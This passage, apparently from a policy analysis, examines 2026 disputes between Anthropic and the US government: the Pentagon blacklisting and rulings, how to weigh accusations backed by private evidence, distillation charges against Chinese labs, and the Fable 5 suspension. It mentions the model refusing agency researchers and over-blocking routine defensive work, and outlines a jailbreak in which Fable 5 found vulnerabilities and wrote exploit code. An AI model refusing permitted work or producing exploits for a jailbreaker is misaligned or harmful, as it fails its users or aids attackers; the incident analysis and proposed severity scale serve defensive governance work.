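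Wording like that would have left the Pentagon free to act while letting Anthropic announce that it had kept its limit. That could have saved face for a while, but Anthropic's staff would have found the exception as soon as they read the contract. The Pentagon had also called an earlier proposal its "best and final" offer, but Michael's new draft in March showed that it was still willing to negotiate. Other suppliers may remember that.

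### Whether the wind-down saved face

Mowshowitz's first reaction to Trump's order was "Face saved." The government could say it had dismissed a disobedient supplier, Anthropic could keep its limits, and the Pentagon would have six months to find a replacement or quietly extend the deadline. He hoped the dispute would end there.

Anthropic might have found it easier to present the split as a dignified parting if the government had only ordered a phase-out. But Hegseth's ban on contractors followed about an hour later, and Trump's post had also called Anthropic's staff "nut jobs" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out.

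The wind-down protected the military from losing Claude overnight, but it also made the official reason for the blacklisting harder to believe. Anthropic could point out that the Pentagon was calling Claude an urgent danger while requiring it for up to six more months. That contradiction is weaker than it looks, because abruptly removing software from working systems can be more dangerous than leaving it there for a while. On March 5 the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, or by early September. By late September the Pentagon was working to a deadline of September 30, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

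### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked one designation and the wider bans in March, then ruled against them on August 27. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

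| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law in question? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, and the government had no evidence of one | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of a contract dispute |
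| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| What happened to the designation? | Lin struck it down | The court upheld it |

Lin found the evidence weak. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do something similar, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism distinguished it from them.

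She also faulted the procedure, because officials had not explained why milder measures would fail and Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract. Pentagon regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

At a hearing in July, government lawyers made a stronger technical argument, calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. No test can cover every situation in which a model will be used in a war. But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

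In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as accepting the company's "noble intentions", but he held that the law depends on what a supplier does rather than why. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

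Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found this fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had given little weight to similar evidence, noting that the CDC had been using a commercial model and that the executive who questioned an operation had done nothing to stop it.

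The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, according to the National Law Review. On free speech, the majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and had kept negotiating after Amodei's articles appeared. Lin, by contrast, had thought the continued talks showed that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

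Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) supports part of the majority's reasoning, arguing that refusing to sell a product for certain uses is not speech. Such a refusal can certainly explain a cancelled contract, but it is a much weaker explanation for forbidding unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic. Lin considered that ban as well as a designation, while the appeals court considered only a designation limited to Pentagon work. This difference may explain some of their disagreement about motive, but not all of it, because Lin found that the designation before her was also retaliation.

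Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review adds that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could also be blacklisted under that reading.

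Katsas had a reasonable answer to part of this, since a soldier whose system fails is in the same danger even if its maker meant well. But an open restriction, unlike hidden sabotage, lets the Pentagon choose another product before anyone depends on the restricted one. His reasoning could also apply to any lab that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, including the rivals that took the Pentagon's contracts.

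Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, which is a small sample. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies can still use it.

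### What a court can settle

The courts can decide whether the government punished Anthropic lawfully, but their rulings can't give either side what it wanted in February. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and it need not buy Claude even if Anthropic wins every appeal. A win for the government still wouldn't give it Anthropic's permission to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

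A judge can't order the two sides to trust each other, but parts of the government already trust Anthropic enough to work with it. On April 17, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. The government and Anthropic also settled a separate dispute that began with an export order in June.

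The terms of use are a matter for a contract or for Congress. If Congress banned agencies from buying Americans' records without a warrant, "all lawful uses" would no longer include the surveillance that Amodei described, and the Pentagon would give up much less by accepting Anthropic's limit on it. The dispute over autonomous weapons would be harder to settle by law, because Amodei's objection depends on how reliable the models are, which changes with each new model.

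## Accusations when the evidence is private

When the Pentagon called Anthropic a danger to its systems, it had to give Judge Lin its reasons, and she could see that they were weak. Most accusations about AI safety are never examined this way. A lab may say that a rival is stealing its work, or an agency may say that a model is dangerous, without releasing the evidence. Everyone else has to decide how much to believe, knowing that the accuser may gain from being believed.

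### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 new models are dangerous. A detector, such as a capability evaluation, fires for 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. That is 90 dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. If the people running the detector report honestly, half of the alarms they report are real, so a reported alarm should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 50 percent.

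Now suppose the accuser profits from alarms and also raises an alarm in half of the cases where the detector is silent. This adds alarms about 5 dangerous models the detector missed and 405 safe ones it correctly passed. Only 95 of the 590 alarms now concern a dangerous model, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous to only about 16 percent.

A listener often can't tell whether an accuser is honest or exaggerating. If the two kinds are equally common, an alarm raises the listener's belief to 24 percent, less than half of what an honest accuser's evidence warrants. Listeners had reason to discount Amazon's 2026 report on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in this way, because Amazon also develops models.

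If an accuser who likes raising alarms stays silent, the detector must have been silent too, so the chance of danger falls to about 1 percent, the same as with an honest accuser. More generally, a statement against the speaker's own interest, such as an admission of danger by a lab that faces a recall, can be believed with little discounting.

A second source helps only if it adds evidence. If another detector also fires, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, belief rises from 16 percent to 63 percent. Someone who only repeats the accusation leaves belief unchanged. If an honest inspector confirms that the first detector fired, belief returns to 50 percent, the most that detector's signal can support on its own.

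How strongly a listener must believe an accusation before acting on it depends on what the accuser wants done. If a precaution means losing 1 to prevent a loss of 10, it is worth taking whenever the danger is more than 10 percent likely, so even the inflated alarm is enough. If it means losing 4, the danger must be more than 40 percent likely, so the listener should act on the honest alarm and ignore the inflated one.

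### When silence counts against someone

The accused party often has evidence of its own. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why we should expect a party that can prove good news about itself to do so. Their examples were sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the argument also applies to labs.

Suppose labs' models range evenly from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very dangerous), and any lab can prove its model's true level for free. At first, a regulator assumes that a silent lab's model is average, at 5. Every lab below 5 then does better by proving its level. Once those labs have done so, the silent ones average 7.5, so labs between 5 and 7.5 prove their levels too. This continues until only the labs with the most dangerous models are silent, and the regulator can assume the worst about them without forcing any lab to disclose.

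The argument fails when providing proof harms the lab. Suppose proving its level harms a lab as much as being rated 2 points more dangerous. Labs above 6 then stay silent, and the regulator rates them all at 8. A lab at 6.5 could improve its rating by only 1.5 points by proving its level, which is less than the 2-point harm. If the harm exceeds 5 points, no lab speaks, and the regulator learns nothing from silence. The harm can be very large when the proof contains a trade secret, such as the data or methods behind a model.

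Proof can also be impossible. If half of all labs have no way to prove their level, labs that could prove theirs will stay silent when it is above about 5.9. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so it can only rate every silent lab at 5.9. This problem is acute when a lab denies misconduct. A lab accused of training on a rival's output could open its records, but it would struggle to show that they were complete.

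Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also applies to accusers. An accuser deserves suspicion if it could easily show its evidence but doesn't, though less if it has a good reason for secrecy.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often have a good reason to keep their evidence private. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied states that hold intelligence about another state's secret nuclear work. These states want to expose the violation, but publishing the evidence may reveal the spy or satellite that supplied it, which would make later violations harder to catch.

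Disclosing evidence about AI can cause two more problems. Evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon may itself be instructions for making one. An accuser may also have to reveal how good its own models or tests are, which can change a race because developers balance performance and safety partly based on how capable they think their rivals are. But secrecy is not always safer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which raises the risk for everyone.

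Carnegie and Carson propose a third party that can examine secret evidence and act on it without spreading it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. As the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The arrangement gives extra influence to states with good spies, since they choose what to share with the agency. It also requires outsiders to take the agency's conclusions on trust.

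Another remedy is to publish part of the evidence. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the UN Security Council to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. The recordings and photographs were real, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Listeners could check the evidence Powell presented but had no way of knowing what he had left out.

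An accuser can also back up its warning by acting on it at its own expense. A company that calls a component unsafe and removes it from its own products gives up something that a company whose detector had found nothing would rather keep. As with any costly signal, this works only if removing the component would not have been worthwhile anyway.

### Warnings between rival labs

Labs racing each other have a particular reason to distrust warnings from rivals, because a lab that slows down for safety loses ground. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, analyzes two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

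The paper's main result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is when a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it demands more evidence of danger before acting than any warning is likely to provide. As a result, even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action.

The detector example roughly shows how such a trap can arise, though it is much simpler than the paper's model. Suppose a safety project saves a lab from a loss of 10 if the danger is real. Each lab loses 3 by doing the project if both do it, but a lab that does it alone falls behind and loses 6. One lab's detector fires, so it believes the danger is 50 percent likely. Its expected benefit from the project is 5, so it would gladly join a shared project but won't go alone. It warns its rival, which suspects it of exaggerating and believes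 the danger is only 24 percent likely. The rival's expected benefit is therefore 2.4, which is less than the 3 it would lose by joining. Neither lab acts, although both would have if the rival had seen the detector fire.

The paper finds that a lab in this position can undermine trust in shared evidence if it discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab can run the test 20 times with independent errors, and announces only that a test has fired. Even a safe model will set off at least one alarm 88 percent of the time, so the announcement raises the belief that the model is unsafe from 10 percent to just 11. The same result would have been much stronger evidence if the lab had said beforehand how many tests it would run and then published all the results.

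The paper also concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. In the example, a rival whose own detector also fired would put the danger at 74 percent and would act even alone. A rival that can nearly reproduce a finding is probably nearly as advanced, so warnings should work best between closely matched labs and worst when one lab is far ahead and has discovered something nobody else can test.

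The paper uses its model to examine how easily labs could manipulate current early warning systems. It also offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming (when an AI system covertly works against its developers).

Even a credible warning might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the loser gets almost nothing. In this model, a limited disaster convinces everyone that the stakes are higher but barely changes the pressure to deploy first. If a lab trusts itself more than its rival to avoid catastrophe, the disaster gives it a reason to go faster. A warning helps in this model only if it leads to new rules that change what the labs stand to gain, such as legal liability for harm or an obligation to share extraordinary profits. A warning may have to overcome the different obstacles in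 both models.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model can break the competitor's terms of service. American companies and officials have accused Chinese labs of doing this since January 2025, when DeepSeek released a cheap model that seemed to rival OpenAI's. OpenAI said then that it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had distilled its models. An executive at the software company Databricks compared the practice to carmakers buying one another's engines and taking them apart, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*.

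A much more detailed accusation came in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China:

| Lab | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the lab |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account data and infrastructure, with timing that matched the lab's public product plans |
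| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Account data that led to specific researchers |

Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Details like these are somewhat more believable than a general charge of theft because they are easier to refute. A falsely accused lab could point to a wrong date or name. But outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to confirm the details, and publishing the logs would show the accused labs how to avoid detection. Anthropic instead published a summary and passed technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities, who could look for the same accounts in their own records.

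Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It used the post to argue for chip export controls, which it had long supported and which hold back the labs it was accusing. It claimed that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Counts of exchanges can't establish that, and DeepSeek, the lab that had caused the most alarm in Washington, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. The evidence that the labs used Claude without permission is much better than the evidence that they owed their success to it.

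The dispute grew in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that stunned the American industry. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Moonshot and put it on the Entity List, which would severely restrict its access to American chips, software and cloud services, as The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* explains. Within days China's commerce ministry replied that the charges had no factual or legal basis. It added that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The ministry's statement, as reported, named no company and gave no figures, and Beijing had reason to make the countercharge whether or not it was true, so a listener can learn very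 little from it.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu that month, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Their response suggested that the two sides could at least negotiate over how to distinguish ordinary distillation from theft.

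In September three US security agencies joined the accusation and extended it to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies judge that the Chinese government probably knew. They have their own intelligence, so their accusation could count as independent evidence. But if they relied mainly on the American labs' logs, they have confirmed the labs' reading of those logs without adding a second source.

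Some of the agencies' details appear to be wrong. They say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may be right about the distillation and wrong about the dates. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI had made it free for anyone to download. Such mistakes don't clear the companies, but they are a reason to rely less on any single claim that outsiders can't check.

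Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry repeated that distillation was common practice around the world. Denying an act is consistent with saying the act would be acceptable, but the second defense makes the denial less convincing.

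The best outside evidence came from China. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, The Straits Times reported. These documents weren't written to help Washington, so they can be taken largely at face value. They show that the practice is widespread and that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper. They don't show who opened Anthropic's 24,000 accounts, and distillation as such is not illegal.

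When Reuters asked the Commerce Department for comment that month, the department referred to earlier statements, including Bessent's July threat. Meanwhile, American labs can impose a penalty themselves without convincing anyone. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' advice, which includes secretly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model or varying the answers they get. This avoids a public quarrel and reveals nothing about how labs detect distillation. But a customer whom a lab wrongly suspects will get worse answers without hearing the accusation or having a chance to rebut it.

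### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A warning that accuses nobody can also be hard to believe when the evidence is private. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

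Cryptographers normally judge a claim like this by checking it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. No production system used HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered nobody. On November 30 the company published a theoretical quantum attack on two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and outside experts said the attack was far from practical. A cryptographer at IBM estimated that it would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The December weaknesses, however, were in cryptography already in use, so publishing the details could have helped attackers before anyone had time to switch.

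Both companies stood to gain from the announcement, which advertised how capable their unreleased models were, but they also had something to lose. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to suspend this research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Exaggerating a finding that alarms security agencies is risky, particularly when those agencies have seen the evidence.

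Governments served as the trusted third party. On December 2 the NSA had told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said such a statement from the agency was "not business as usual" (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use (Smout, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*).

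The British confirmation matters because Whitehouse's agency was not promoting an AI model. If its experts worked through the mathematics, their verdict is close to conclusive that the weakness exists, since a mathematical argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the verdict adds less if they relied on an American summary. Whitehouse gave no specifics, but he kept Britain's target dates of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else, calling the timetable sufficient. An agency that had seen proof of an imminent collapse would be very unlikely to keep those dates, so his decision also gives outsiders some evidence about how severe the weakness is.

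The companies backed their warning by bringing forward their own move to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Moving sooner takes money and engineers, and a company that had made up the weakness would have had less reason to do it. The signal is only moderately strong, because the companies would have had to move eventually and the move protects their own systems.

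The companies also chose well which details to withhold. A network operator doesn't need to know which algorithm is weak, because the remedy is the same for all of them and the companies said it was sound. Governments had already been urging operators to switch because of quantum computers, so the companies only had to persuade them to switch sooner. That takes far less proof than justifying sanctions over the distillation charges would.

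Withholding the details left room for guesswork. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him and that people should "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" was affected. Those two families of algorithms protect much of the internet. Readers could not tell whether Prince was describing what he had learned or recommending caution. Foreign governments could also guess that American labs can already read their messages, and might speed up their own programs in response.

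Cryptography offers an unusual way to narrow that uncertainty, depending on what the companies found. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The owner of such an attack could keep the code secret and still prove that it works by breaking a challenge set by an outsider. A result that speeds up an attack but leaves it too slow to carry out can't be demonstrated this way. Outsiders would need to examine the proof, and even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it states the right theorem. The joint statement included no demonstration, as one would expect if the attacks are still impractical, but also if the companies had a working attack and wanted to keep it secret.

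## The Fable 5 suspension and how it was settled

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down worldwide that night. The public could not see the evidence for the order, but the two sides examined it together, and the department lifted the order 18 days later.

### From release to shutdown

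On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

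Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got round some of the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

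Some officials were already uneasy. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

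According to a person close to Anthropic cited in Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, officials first asked for Amodei around noon on June 12, and he was on the phone with them within 75 minutes. Unnamed sources on the company's side say the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

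The order technically let Americans keep using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so by 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the letter amounted to a shutdown, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

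### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's version under his own name. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Much of the rest of that version comes from unnamed officials. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork".

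Anthropic answered on the record the same night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding. The order itself, its timing and the shutdown are well documented. The calls that came before it are not:

| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
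|---|---|---|
| Amodei's answer | Sacks, on the record: he refused to fix or withdraw the model | Unnamed source: the company never refused to fix anything |
| What officials explained | Unnamed official: they begged the company for hours to work with them | Official statement: the letter gave no specifics, and the evidence was only verbal |
| Amodei's availability | Unnamed officials: the company said he was at a wellness retreat | Spokesperson: "absolutely false" |
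| The release itself | Unnamed official: Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead | Company: the government had explicitly approved it |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. More than five hours passed between noon and the letter, so officials could have spent hours asking for cooperation and also set a 90-minute deadline. Whether Amodei "refused" may depend on what he thought they were asking. Anthropic didn't announce its fix until 18 days later, so on June 12 the only way to meet a 90-minute deadline was to withdraw the model. If Amodei declined to do that but offered to work on the flaw, each side could believe its own account.

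Amazon had already shared its finding with Anthropic, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it took to be the basis for the order. Its complaint about missing details therefore applies to the government's explanation of why the finding threatened national security, which it did not have.

### Who knew what

The government had Amazon's report, and a US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests. It may have had intelligence too. Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was serious, keeping it from Anthropic was a mistake, unless officials had a source to protect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks,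 so three days after the launch it should still have had the records to look for such a group.

Anthropic had the model, so it could compare it with others, and it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with access to those models could check it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point as Anthropic in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Officials had told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's comparisons contradict that, at least for the technique in Amazon's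 report.

Although Amazon is a rival, it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a false alarm would have damaged its own investment. That is a good reason to believe the jailbreak worked, but not that it was dangerous. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

Even if each side had known everything the other knew, they could still have disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was, because they had no agreed scale for measuring severity. An official could reasonably worry about any gap in the safeguards of a model this good at hacking, since the next person to try might get further. Anthropic thought the gap exposed only the safety margin it had built for this purpose. Two weeks into the dispute, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American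 Security (CNAS), still described the severity as contested.

### How the talks reached a deal

Talks began the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government, and that Anthropic sent co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck. Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday.

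The officials' demand seems to have been one obstacle, because a company can't accept terms it is unable to carry out, however much it wants to settle. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no AI model can meet that standard, and Anthropic had said much the same when it launched Fable 5.

By Thursday, June 18, Politico was reporting a different approach, in which the two sides would restore access and work out how to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon, then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Unlike perfect security, the classifier was something Anthropic could deliver and the government could test.

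The figure applies to single attempts, though. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use of the model to catch people who keep trying.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This gave Lutnick a reason to lift the order without having to trust Anthropic. But if the old safeguards were that strong, there was less reason to suspend the model.

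The deal made the service worse for users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and a weaker model then answers them. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicted that the new classifier would make this problem worse.

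The government restored access in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it. The State of AI reported that Lutnick could change the list of partners or reimpose the license requirement. He therefore risked little by starting with them. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

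Both sides then described the result as a success, and neither had to admit that it had been wrong on June 12. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", presenting the suspension as a review that the model had passed. Anthropic called the resolution constructive but still said that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. Sacks had made this easier on the first weekend by saying that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and that the problem should be "easily resolved".

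### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments with the announcement:

1. It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
2. It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
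3. It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power.
4. It will work with the government and other labs toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick described the deal in similar terms in his letter lifting the controls, the Atlantic Council reports. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

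Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already spent nearly two years working with the government on testing models before release. The commitments don't specify how early "early access" is or how much computing power counts as significant, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has kept them. In December Anthropic told the government about its cryptographic findings before telling the public, but OpenAI did the same, so the June promises may not have influenced Anthropic's decision.

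Anthropic has kept a smaller promise that is easier to check. It opened a program on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, for people who find possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also proposed the scale that both sides had lacked in June, to be developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would judge a jailbreak on four criteria:

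- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

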